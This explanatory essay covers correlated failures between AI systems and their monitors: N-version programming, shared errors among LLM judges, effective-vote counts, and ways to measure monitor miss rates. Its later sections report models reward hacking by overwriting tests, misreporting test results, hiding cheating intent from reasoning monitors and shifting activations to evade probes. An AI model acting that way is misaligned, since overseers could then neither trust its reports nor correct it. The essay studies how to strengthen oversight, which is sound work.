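A reviewer can start in a fresh conversation, read the original evidence and still miss the fault that the coding agent missed. Suppose the agent and the reviewer each fail on 10% of cases. The simplest estimate of how often both fail is the product of the two rates, 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. This is correct only if the failures are independent, meaning the reviewer has a 10% chance of failing whether or not the agent has failed. If the two always fail on the same cases, both fail on 10% of all cases and the review catches none of the agent's failures.

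An AI system and its monitor usually share some of their mistakes because of common-cause failures, in which one cause makes both fail on the same case. For example, the programmer might ask for refunds to be rounded without specifying up or down. If the agent and the reviewer both assume that refunds round up, the reviewer will approve a repair that the bank rejects. A false entry in a log that both read would have the same effect.

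### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from the same specification without consulting each other. A computer runs all the versions on each input and takes the majority's answer. If three versions each failed independently on 10% of inputs, at least two would fail on only 2.8% of them (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³).

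In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published the first large test of whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (Baudry and Monperrus, 2014) recounts that students wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple antimissile system, all from the same requirements document. Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million random inputs. The programs contained very few faults, but some of them failed on the same inputs significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

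### Why programs written separately fail together

In 1985, Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had given a mathematical reason to expect this result. Their model assigns each input a difficulty, θ, which is the chance that a version fails on it if someone picks that version at random from all those that programmers might have written. If two versions are picked independently, both fail on that input with probability θ × θ. Averaging over all inputs gives:

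P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

E stands for the average over inputs. The second step follows from the definition of variance, Var(θ) = E[θ²] − E[θ]². The term E[θ]² is the rate of joint failure that the product rule predicts. Because a variance can't be negative, two versions fail together at least as often as the product rule predicts, and exactly as often only if every input is equally difficult.

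Suppose that 90% of cases are easy, with a failure rate of 0.02, and 10% are hard, with a failure rate of 0.5:

average failure rate = 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.068, or 6.8%

both fail = 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.5² ≈ 0.025, or 2.5%

product rule = 0.068² ≈ 0.0046, or 0.46%

Joint failures are about 5.5 times as common as the product rule predicts, and nearly all of them occur on hard cases. Once one version has failed, the other has a 37% chance of failing too, because the first failure is evidence that the case is hard. This can happen even if the programmers didn't copy from each other.

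The result assumes that both versions come from the same pool, so that the same inputs are hard for both. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to versions made by deliberately different methods. Each method has its own difficulties, θ₁ and θ₂:

P(both fail) = E[θ₁] × E[θ₂] + Cov(θ₁, θ₂)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the two methods tend to have trouble with the same cases, and negative if one tends to do well where the other does badly. Joint failures are rarer than the product rule predicts only when Cov is negative. In the example above, suppose the second method also has trouble with 10% of cases, but a different 10%. Both methods then fail on 0.23% of cases, half of what the rule predicts.

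Ordinary software offers examples of both outcomes. Baudry and Monperrus describe a study of 181 bugs reported in four database products from different makers. Only four of the bugs affected two products, and none affected more. In another study of 13 operating systems, even the two with the most dissimilar failures had a 9.7% rate of shared failure. The database result may look better partly because the researchers started from bugs already noticed in one product.

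### Coding agents repeat the experiment

Hiring several teams of programmers is expensive, but coding agents can produce dozens of versions cheaply. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave Knight and Leveson's specification to 23 models in five harnesses, and asked for programs in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 programs requested, 48 passed 200 preliminary tests. The researchers then ran those 48 on a million random inputs and counted the inputs on which at least two failed. Under independence, the expected count is:

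expected shared failures = 1,000,000 × (1 − P₀ − P₁)

Here P₀ is the probability that no version fails on an input and P₁ the probability that exactly one does. Both come from multiplying the versions' individual success and failure rates. The formula gave about 115 inputs, and the actual number was 429.

Most of the overlap came from one mistake. Two of the program's 15 conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which depends on the smallest circle that contains them. Many versions instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points. If the points lie almost in a line, that circle is far larger than necessary, and the program wrongly reports that they don't fit. This mistake appeared in programs written in different languages and by different agents. Of the 146 pairs in which the programs used different languages and both failed at least once,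 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

Ron and colleagues also tested all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, taking the majority vote within each group. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Ron and colleagues consider this strong evidence that N-version programming with agents is useful, even though the failures were correlated.

Voting corrected almost every isolated mistake but gave the wrong answer when two members of a group had made the same one. The worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs, whereas no group of three failed on more than 419. About 68% of groups never failed, and the rest failed on an average of about 416 inputs. A few extra tests with points almost in a line would probably have helped the groups that failed more than a fourth program would. The experiment used a single specification, so the benefit of voting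 could be quite different for other software.

A study of more varied tasks found a smaller gain. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 contest problems in five languages. They compared the gain from voting with the gain that independent failures would have produced:

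effectiveness = (vote's reliability − members' average reliability) ÷ (reliability if independent − members' average reliability)

With five programs, voting raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain possible if their mistakes were independent. When all five came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Changing the wording of the prompt made almost no difference. The programs' mistakes also overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, than on ordinary inputs, and unusual cases are where an overseer most needs a second opinion.

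### When two models give the same wrong answer

When two models both get a question wrong, the overseer can still notice a problem if their answers differ. If the truth is 8% and the models answer 12% and 4%, she can tell that at least one of them is wrong, but if both answer 12%, she has no disagreement to alert her.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer. On Helm, Stanford's leaderboard, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions. Pairs of models chose the same answer on 60% of the questions that both got wrong, while random choices among the wrong options would have matched a third of the time. On a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with about 13% by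 chance.

Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. On Helm, an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy was associated with 5.5 percentage points more agreement, and a shared company with 2.2 points more. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the same increase in accuracy was associated with 1.4 points more agreement, and a shared company with 6.6 points more.

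Goel and colleagues developed a more detailed measure that also uses the probability a model gives to each option. In Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, they call it κp and define it for multiple-choice questions as:

observed = average over questions of the sum of p₁(option) × p₂(option)

expected = a₁ × a₂ + (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × average of 1 ÷ (number of options − 1)

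κp = (observed − expected) ÷ (1 − expected)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two models assign to an option, and a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities they assign to the correct one. "Expected" is the agreement between two independent models that are as accurate as these two and spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. κp is 0 when the models agree no more than expected, and 1 when they agree completely.

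Two good models will often agree just by being right, so κp has to correct for expected agreement. For example, suppose two models assign the correct option average probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7 on questions with four options. The expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 ÷ 3 = 0.58. If the observed agreement is 0.79, κp is 0.21 ÷ 0.42 = 0.5.

Goel and colleagues used κp to test whether models judge similar models more leniently. Nine judge models marked written answers as right or wrong without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the test, Llama-3.1-70B got 51% right and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%.

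This is probably because a judge that would make the same mistake as the model it marks will accept the wrong answer. Kim and colleagues found the same kind of inflation when they used one model's answers as the key for marking others, especially for weaker models from the same company.

It is unclear whether better models make more similar mistakes. Kim, Goel and their colleagues found that they do, but Nogueira and colleagues found that the stronger models in their study failed in more distinctive ways than the weaker ones. The studies used different tasks and measures. Nogueira and colleagues compared which tests each program failed, but not whether the wrong outputs matched. On multiple-choice questions, errors in the answer key could also make good models' mistakes look more similar than they are, because the models would give the same correct answers that the key marks wrong.

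Models' forecasting errors are also highly correlated, but the correlation is easy to misread. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. Spiro cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

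With this definition, forecasters' errors are correlated to some extent just because they are predicting the same events. Two people who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, although neither had made a distinctive mistake. The 0.77 therefore can't be compared directly with correlations between right-or-wrong verdicts. All three models also overestimated how likely events were, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared fault.

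Many of these models are now old. Goel's judges came from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Ministral families. Ron and colleagues tested programs by models including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of these studies, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) measured the newest judges, GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and also found strong overlap. None of the studies covers GPT-6 Astra.

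### How many votes a panel is worth

For a panel, the effective number of votes is the number of fully independent judges that would carry as much information. With n judges and an average correlation of ρ between the errors of any two, it is:

n_eff = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

The formula comes from survey statistics. The average of n independent votes has 1/n the variance of a single vote. When the votes are correlated, the variance shrinks only by a factor of n_eff, which falls from n when ρ is 0 to 1 when ρ is 1, where the whole panel counts as one vote.

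Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this to nine models from seven developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, barely more often than the best single model, which was right 71.8% of the time. Kohli estimated that nine independent models with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%.

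All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their mistakes were independent, the expected number would be less than one. On 29 of the 51, they all chose the same wrong answer, so an overseer who saw only their votes would have had no warning. The nine were unanimous on 319 items, so about 9% of their unanimous verdicts were wrong.

Differences in how hard people found the items explained little of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges. Kohli sorted the items into three groups by how much the 100 people disagreed about them, and simulated judges that were independent within each group. This accounted for only about 7% of the gap. The cases that are hard for models are apparently often different from those that divide people, so an overseer who asks for a second opinion only on cases that look difficult to her could miss many of the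 models' shared mistakes.

The result is harder to interpret because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. On those items, a judge could be "wrong" according to the reference answers merely by taking the minority view. Still, a panel on a different task, choosing the better of two AI responses, was also worth only about two independent votes.

A larger panel gives much the same result. Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026), in *SynthAVE*, describe 21 judges that Amazon researchers made by giving three different prompts to each of seven models. The judges checked product data, such as whether a listing supports the claim that a laptop stand is silver. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.36:

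n_eff = 21 ÷ (1 + 20 × 0.36) = 21 ÷ 8.2 ≈ 2.6

More judges would hardly help, because the formula can never exceed 1 ÷ ρ, which here is about 2.8.

The effective number of votes leaves out some things an overseer needs to know, most importantly how often the whole panel fails at once. For example, nine judges might each err on 10% of cases, with a common cause making all nine err on 1% of cases and their errors independent on the rest. The correlation between any two judges is only about 0.09, and the formula gives the panel 5.2 effective votes. Five independent judges with the same error rate would all be wrong on one case in 100,000, but these nine are all wrong on at least one in 100. Adding a hundred more judges with the same weakness wouldn't bring that rate below one in 100.

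The formula also treats every judge as equally good, so it can't show whether combining a weak judge with a strong one gives worse results than the strong judge alone. Calculating ρ requires cases with known answers. Methods that estimate unseen faults from what two monitors find have a related weakness, since they also depend on how independent the monitors are.

### Trying to make mistakes more separate

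The easiest remedy is to use a model from another developer, but this helps only partly. In the study by Nogueira and colleagues, the gains from voting were almost twice as large for programs from mixed models as for programs from a single model, but less than half of what they would have been if the programs' mistakes had been independent. In Amazon's experiment, three models with one prompt each were right 91.8% of the time, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts.

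Models from different companies can make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from Writer, another AI company, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated link between the two. An overseer can avoid such pairs by comparing models on past cases with known answers before choosing a reviewer.

She could also choose a different kind of judge. Rao and Callison-Burch tested two "decision models", TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no reasoning. The decision models and ordinary language models judged work such as chemistry answers, health advice and learners' essays against written criteria. The researchers had expected the two kinds of judge to make mistakes in different places.

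The models mostly made the same mistakes. When Jev was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Larger models from the same vendors also repeated the mistakes. Sending the decision models' uncertain cases to a language model saved money, but it raised accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even when the researchers used the known answers to choose the best threshold.

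Two things limit how far this result applies to different methods in general. The Decider is a retrained language model, Qwen3.8-27B, so its design is less unusual than its output suggests. On most of the graded scales, nearly all the judges also gave lower marks than the human raters. The raters may have followed conventions that the written criteria didn't mention. If so, that omission was a common cause of the judges' lower marks, and choosing different judges could not remove it.

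Giving two models different evidence may do more to separate their mistakes than choosing different models. All of Rao and Callison-Burch's judges read the same submission and the same criteria. By contrast, McKenzie and colleagues combined language models with activation probes, which read internal states that the language models had no access to. The combination sometimes did better than either alone. The falsified test result in the experiment by Dai and colleagues is an even clearer case. It would have misled any monitor that read the model's traffic, whichever company had built the monitor, but not one that read the computer's own log.

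Different training data might help too, but none of these studies varied the data while keeping everything else the same. Spiro suggests that overlapping data, similar training from human feedback and similar architectures contributed to the correlated forecasts, but doesn't try to separate their effects. The five radiology networks that repeated 138 of the software's errors had all learned from the same scans, but nobody knows how many of those errors training on different scans would have prevented.

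People are the most obvious reviewers who learned differently from a model. On Kohli's sentence pairs, human annotators came out at 5.8 effective votes, but this comparison favours them somewhat because the reference answers were also human majority opinions. Spiro found signs that models inherit some human mistakes. Before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters' errors varied across subjects in a pattern similar to the models', though he compared only five subject categories. A human reviewer may therefore share some of a model's misconceptions, especially common ones.

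More complex ways of counting votes don't solve the problem. When every judge is wrong in the same way, no weighting of their votes produces the right answer. Kohli tried giving accurate judges more weight and estimating each judge's typical errors. Even with access to the correct answers, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

### Why a correlated check can still be worth having

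A second check can still be useful when its mistakes overlap with the first one's. In the Eckhardt and Lee example, a single version fails on 6.8% of cases and two fail together on 2.5%, so the second check catches almost two-thirds of the first one's failures. It would catch 93% if the two failed independently, as the product rule assumes. Whether the second check is worth adding depends on how much harm a failure would do.

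Amazon's panel checked 12,726 program-generated labels for mistakes. It disagreed with 1,416 of them, and human experts reviewed each of these and found that 946 were wrong. The experts also read a sample of 400 labels that the panel had accepted, and they rejected 12. These figures suggest that the panel missed about 22% of the wrong labels and flagged about 4% of the correct ones. The first estimate is rough because it depends on those 12 cases.

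The panel was thus worth only about 2.6 votes, but it let the experts find most of the errors by reading 11% of the labels, at a computing cost of $290.50. It was much less reliable as a substitute for the experts, since its answer was right in only 786 of the 1,416 disputed cases. Its disagreement therefore justified checking a label but not changing it automatically.

Scarinci and colleagues report that no single judge did better than the full panel, whereas Kohli found that the best judge usually beat the majority. But the best judge was Qwen3-32B on Kohli's main dataset and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on another, and he could identify it only because he had the answers. An overseer without labelled cases doesn't know which judge to prefer, so a panel at least protects her from picking a bad one. If she has labelled cases, she may be able to find a single judge that is both cheaper and more accurate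 than a panel.

### A check that needs only one kind of separateness

Some checks work without broad independence because they guard against one specific failure. In an example from computer security, the system being evaluated is a compiler, a program that translates human-readable source code into an executable that a computer can run.

An attacker can alter a compiler's executable so that it inserts malicious code into the programs it compiles, including new copies of itself. The compiler's source code then shows no sign of the attack, but recompiling it with the corrupted compiler produces another corrupted compiler. Paul Karger and Roger Schell described this danger in 1974, and Ken Thompson made it famous in his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust".

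Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, proved that a second compiler can expose the attack, building on an idea that Henry Spencer had posted online in 1998. In the simplest case, where the suspect compiler was originally compiled by an earlier copy of itself, the method has three steps:

1. Use a trusted compiler to translate the suspect compiler's source code. The result is a new compiler.
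2. Use this new compiler to translate the same source code again.
3. Compare the second result with the suspect executable, bit by bit.

The compiler produced in the first step will usually differ from the suspect executable, because two compilers can translate the same program into different instructions. But if the suspect executable has no hidden additions, the two should behave identically, since both come from the same source code. They should therefore produce identical translations, which the third step tests. A hidden addition would show up as a difference between the translations.

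The method also works only if the compiler always gives the same output for the same input and the trusted compiler interprets the programming language the way the source code requires. Wheeler demonstrated the method on four compilers, including the large, widely used GCC and a small one that had been deliberately corrupted.

The trusted compiler doesn't have to be better than the suspect one or fully independent of it. It can be slow and have bugs, and it can even contain malicious code, as long as that code doesn't affect the result of this test. A bug that does affect the result will probably cause a mismatch, which leads to an investigation rather than false reassurance. The danger is that the trusted compiler inserts the same hidden code as the suspect one. The user therefore needs good reason to believe only that it doesn't, which is much easier to establish than general independence.

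A match shows only that the executable corresponds to its source code. The source code could itself contain something malicious, so someone still has to read it.

The programmer can use the same reasoning with her coding agent. If she suspects that it misreported a test, only the exit code has to come from outside the agent. Even another copy of the agent's model could probably compare that code with the report safely. If she wants to know whether the repair handles every kind of payment, she can't name in advance the one mistake that the agent and the reviewer must not share. A gap in her instructions could mislead both, or both could misunderstand how refunds work or overlook bank transfers. She therefore has more reason here to use a different developer's model, gather fresh evidence or ask a colleague who knows the payment system.

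## Testing a monitor, and what happens when its verdict is used in training

Before the programmer relies on a reviewer, she needs to know how often it is wrong. She can easily count false alarms because she investigates every flag. Misses are harder to count because nobody investigates the runs the reviewer doesn't flag, so a missed fault looks the same in her records as a sound repair until a customer complains. OpenAI has the same difficulty with the monitor of its own coding agents.

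The overseer therefore has to look for the monitor's misses. She can plant faults and see whether the monitor finds them, read a random sample of the runs it passed, or compare what two monitors found.

### Planted faults

A planted fault is a known error that someone places in the monitored material to test the monitor. Suppose the programmer adds an error to each of 300 sound repairs, and the monitor finds all 300. It may still miss some faults, because it could have been lucky. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of finding all n planted faults is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

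(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With no misses in 300 planted faults, the upper bound on the miss rate is about 1%. With no misses in 30, it is about 10%, so small tests leave a lot of doubt. A single miss in 300 raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%. The log comparison by Dai and colleagues found 64 of 66 planted alterations, a miss rate of 3%, but by the same reasoning the true rate could be as high as 9%.

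The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. The same error copied into 300 files is closer to one trial than to 300.

The bound also applies only to faults like the planted ones. A monitor that detects every double charge might miss every failed bank transfer. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained an activation probe to detect invented facts in short biographies. It caught 68% of the bad cases in its own training data, but only about 30% of those that appeared when a model learned by itself to pad its biographies. Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, cite similar work in which monitors trained on cheating that models were asked to do could miss cheating that arose during training.

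Researchers can get more realistic faults by leaving a loophole in a task instead of planting an error. They let the model work normally, then use tests it can't see to find out whether it cheated. In *hacktrace* (2026), a study of monitors for coding models, hidden tests and a separate judge supply the labels, and the monitor sees neither. The model produces these faults itself, which matters because stock examples can hide weaknesses such as self-attribution bias. But the researchers still choose the loophole, so the test covers only the kinds of cheating they thought of.

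### Random audits

Reading a random sample of unflagged runs can uncover faults that nobody thought to plant. Suppose the monitor flags 500 of 10,000 runs, and the programmer confirms that 400 of these are faulty. She then reads 300 of the 9,500 unflagged runs and finds three faults, or 1%. This suggests that the monitor missed about 95 faults in total:

estimated miss rate = 95 ÷ (400 + 95) ≈ 19%

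An estimate based on three cases is very uncertain, with a 95% range from about 5% to about 41%. Even if she found no faults in the sample, by the 3/n rule up to 1% of the unflagged runs could still be faulty, and the miss rate could be as high as 19%. To lower the bound on the miss rate to 5%, she would have to read roughly 1,300 unflagged runs without finding a fault. Audits are the most direct check on real work, but they require a lot of reading when faults are rare.

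The auditor can also miss faults. If the auditor notices only two in three, the monitor has probably missed about 140 faults, not 95. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) deals with this problem in factories, where inspectors overlook some defects, and suggests that estimates should be more precise when two inspectors examine the same items and record which defects both found.

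### Comparing what two monitors find

The overlap between two monitors can be used to estimate how many faults both missed. Suppose monitor A finds 40 faults, monitor B finds 30, and 24 of these are the same. B found 24 of A's 40 faults, or 60%. If B finds 60% of all faults, then its 30 are 60% of the total:

estimated total = 40 × 30 ÷ 24 = 50

The two monitors found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 different faults out of an estimated total of about 50, so about four remain. Someone must check that the flagged cases are real faults before making this estimate, since false alarms would distort the counts.

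The mathematician George Pólya suggested this estimate for proofreaders in 1975, according to *Cardinalities in proofreading* (Klazar, 2025). Biologists had used the same idea much earlier. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012) traces it to 1896, when Petersen estimated how many fish were migrating into the Limfjord in Denmark.

The estimate works only if the monitors find faults independently. Suppose there are N faults, of which A finds a share p and B a share q. If the monitors are independent, the number of faults they both find is pqN, so the formula gives pN × qN ÷ pqN = N. If they tend to find the same faults, the overlap is larger than pqN and the estimate is too low.

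For example, the payment service might contain another 30 faults, all in bank transfers, that neither monitor can detect. The counts would still be 40, 30 and 24, and the estimate would still be 50, but the true total would be 80, leaving 34 faults undetected instead of four. Models often share mistakes, so an overseer who compares two of them should treat the result as a low estimate. The estimate is more trustworthy if the monitors use different evidence, such as the computer's own log and the agent's written reasoning.

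The estimate can also be unreliable when the numbers are small. Klazar proved that for independent proofreaders, the error becomes small relative to the total when a text contains many mistakes, but the proof assumes that each proofreader finds every mistake equally easily. Webster and Kemp showed that common versions of the formula often underestimate the total, with substantial errors in some published uses.

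### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

Conformal risk control is a statistical method for setting a monitor's threshold so that an error rate stays below a chosen limit. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) applies it to monitors that read a model's output as it appears. After each step, a separate verifier model estimates how likely the output is to be sound, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time this estimate falls below the threshold.

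To limit false alarms, the developer collects n sound runs with known labels and picks the highest threshold that satisfies:

(false alarms among the n runs + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ ε

Here ε is the highest false-alarm rate the developer will tolerate. With 199 sound runs and a limit of 5%, the threshold may cause at most 9 false alarms, because (9 + 1) ÷ 200 = 5%. The added 1 assumes the worst case, in which the next run also causes a false alarm. Even then, at most 10 of the 200 runs cause one, and the next run is no more likely than any other to be among them, so its chance of causing a false alarm is at most 5%.

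The developer can limit misses in the same way, by collecting faulty runs and picking the lowest threshold that keeps misses within the limit. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026), which uses this method to check translations of plain language into formal logic, points out that it can't certify a rate below 1 ÷ (n + 1), where n is the number of examples collected. A 1% limit on misses therefore needs at least 99 faulty runs, which most developers don't have.

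This guarantee holds on average over the sets of runs the developer might have collected. With an unlucky set, the true error rate can exceed the limit. Schirmer and colleagues also describe a stricter version, which keeps the rate within the limit for all but a chosen fraction of such sets. This version usually needs more data because, by the 3/n rule, 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1% requires about 300 faulty cases, even if the monitor catches them all.

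A monitor with a guaranteed limit on false alarms can still miss most harmful material. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a summary of the experiments by Schirmer and colleagues, reports that with a 20% limit on false alarms, the monitor caught almost 99.5% of harmful outputs in one collection but only 32% of harmful conversations in another. It kept false alarms under control in both. The main difference was the verifier, which had been trained for that task in the first collection but not in the second.

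The experiments also compared how well monitors detected wrong solutions to mathematics problems when they used a separate verifier or the evaluated model's own confidence in the words it wrote. With false alarms limited to about 30%, monitors that used the verifier caught more than 90% of the wrong solutions, while those that used the model's confidence caught about half. The verifier required more computing than the model's confidence, which took practically none to obtain.

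The guarantee also assumes that new runs resemble the ones used to set the threshold. *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025), which applies a related method to image captions, notes that its guarantee holds under slight changes in the data but not severe ones.

Longer tasks are one such change. Suppose each step of a sound run has a 0.5% chance of scoring below the threshold, independently of the other steps. A run of ten steps then causes a false alarm about 5% of the time, and a run of 100 steps about 39% of the time. The programmer would soon notice the extra false alarms. But an update to her agent could raise the miss rate by a similar amount without her noticing, so she needs to test the monitor again with new planted faults and audits.

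### When the system learns from the monitor's verdict

Training can change conditions in a particularly harmful way because the evaluated system adapts to the monitor. Developers still have a good reason to use a monitor in training, since models sometimes "reward hack", or earn a reward by exploiting a flaw in the task instead of doing it properly. The obvious response is to reduce the reward when a monitor detects this.

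The penalised model in OpenAI's 2025 experiment learned to hide its intent, but it also cheated less than a model trained without the penalty and completed more tasks honestly. The monitor caught almost none of the cheating that remained, so an overseer who relied on its alerts would have thought that the problem had almost disappeared. In one run, the model's reasoning covered possible causes of a bug and gave no hint of cheating, but the model then changed a test so that it checked nothing. The monitor read only the reasoning, and one that also read the edits might have caught more.

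A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a developer has 100 candidate answers, half of them faulty, and keeps those that the monitor passes. The monitor raises no false alarms and catches 90% of the faulty answers, so 50 sound ones and 5 faulty ones get through:

share faulty = 5 ÷ (50 + 5) ≈ 9%

If training lowers the catch rate to 50%, then 25 faulty answers get through:

share faulty = 25 ÷ (50 + 25) ≈ 33%

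Merely discarding the flagged answers doesn't lower the monitor's catch rate, because the monitor had no influence on how the model produced them. Using the verdicts as rewards can lower it, because the model is then rewarded for faults the monitor misses.

### What later experiments found

Wong and colleagues studied this effect in Qwen3-4B, a small open model that they trained without written reasoning. The model could earn the reward on programming problems by overwriting the tests. The researchers penalised answers flagged by an activation probe or by a larger language model acting as judge, but Qwen3-4B still learned to cheat in most runs.

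A monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it worked during training. The researchers also simulated monitors by reversing some of the correct labels at random. Simulated monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time did as well as or better than real ones of equal or higher accuracy. Random errors have no pattern, so the model couldn't learn to exploit them.

The rewards help explain this. A cheating answer earned 3.5 points and lost 3 if the monitor flagged it. With a 90% catch rate, it earned 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 points on average, while an honest attempt earned about 1.25. Cheating would earn more points on average than an honest attempt if the catch rate fell below 75% and nothing else changed. A real monitor's catch rate may start above 75% and drop below it as the model adapts.

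Probes were vulnerable too. The model first exploited mistakes the probe already made, and later its internal states shifted so that the probe gave cheating lower scores. When the researchers left flagged answers out of training instead of penalising them, the states did not shift, but the model still learned kinds of cheating the probe missed.

Stronger penalties suppressed cheating more effectively, but in the harshest setting, 40% of the runs ended with a model that returned only wrong answers.

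Zhou and Tao show why a low score after training is weak evidence of good behaviour. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on programming problems with one visible test and several hidden ones. Two of their monitors estimated how early in its reasoning the model settled on its final answer, because a model that cheats in this task can settle very early. Before training, both monitors scored the cheating answer as more suspicious in about three out of four pairs of one cheating and one honest answer.

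After training, the median score was zero, the least suspicious value, in all six runs with these monitors. But the hidden tests showed that the model cheated in 9% of its answers in one run and 94% in another. In three runs that had the same monitor and settings and differed only in their random seed, the model cheated in 16%, 88% and 94% of its answers, and overseers could not have told these runs apart by the monitor's score.

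Zhou and Tao also tried a probe that failed because its setup changed between testing and training. In the test before training, it read the model's activations at the end of the code. During training, it read them after an extra question and answer that followed the code. Its score was almost zero from the start, and the model cheated in at least 95% of its answers in all three runs. Developers should therefore test a monitor in the same setup where it will be used.

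Training against a monitor sometimes works. Wong and colleagues used their findings to improve the monitors for two other tasks. In one, the model answered patients' questions and could earn part of the reward by agreeing with a wrong diagnosis the patient suggested. In the other, it wrote biographies and could gain by adding false details. With a stronger judge, a lower threshold and easier training problems, this behaviour fell to about the level of a model trained without the loophole. Probes were much less effective on the biographies. The experiments used one small model and loopholes the researchers already understood, so they are only weak evidence about large models with unknown faults.

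Extra training may also repair some of the damage. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) proposes a further stage of training that rewards mutual information between a model's reasoning and its output, which measures how much reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output. In three models whose reasoning had become less informative, this stage restored most or all of what monitors had lost. These models were made for the test, and it is unclear whether the method would recover something that a commercial model had learned to leave out.

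### Keeping a monitor out of training

The simplest precaution is to hold out one monitor and never use its verdict in training. The model gets no reward for satisfying that monitor, so the monitor's score remains better evidence of how the model behaves than the score of a monitor used in training. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly advises developers in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) not to train a model's written reasoning to "look nice", all else being equal.

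The drawback of holding a monitor out of training is that the developer can't use its verdicts to train away the faults they reveal. If a held-out monitor finds that the coding agent often hides unfinished repairs, the developer has to fix this another way or leave it. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* tentatively argues that developers should be more willing to train on imperfect measures of good behaviour. Such training can produce the desired behaviour, though it also partly rewards misbehaviour that the measures don't detect.

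In the earlier calculation, training lowered the catch rate from 90% to 50%, but it might also make faults less common. To keep the share of faulty answers among those that pass at 9%, training would have to reduce faults from 50% of all answers to about 17%. To find out whether it has, a developer needs a measure that was not used in training.

The developer can still act on a held-out monitor's findings by correcting the task. During one OpenAI training run, the model found two ways to cheat in nearly all of its programming tasks. Staff noticed both and fixed the bugs that allowed them, and the cheating dropped sharply. Fixing the task removes the opportunity to cheat without rewarding the model for leaving the cheating out of its reasoning, but people have to understand each loophole before they can close it. Changing the mix of tasks can also help. When Wong and colleagues trained their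 model without a monitor, it learned to cheat in all runs on hard problems but only 60% of runs on easier ones.

A held-out monitor may still share weaknesses with the one used in training. In three of the runs by Wong and colleagues, the judge that set the penalties lost 43 percentage points of accuracy. Three judges from other developers, which the model had never trained against, lost 30 to 34 points. The researchers caution that stronger judges or better instructions might have lost less accuracy, but the result suggests that the held-out check should use different evidence, such as hidden tests, and not just a different model.

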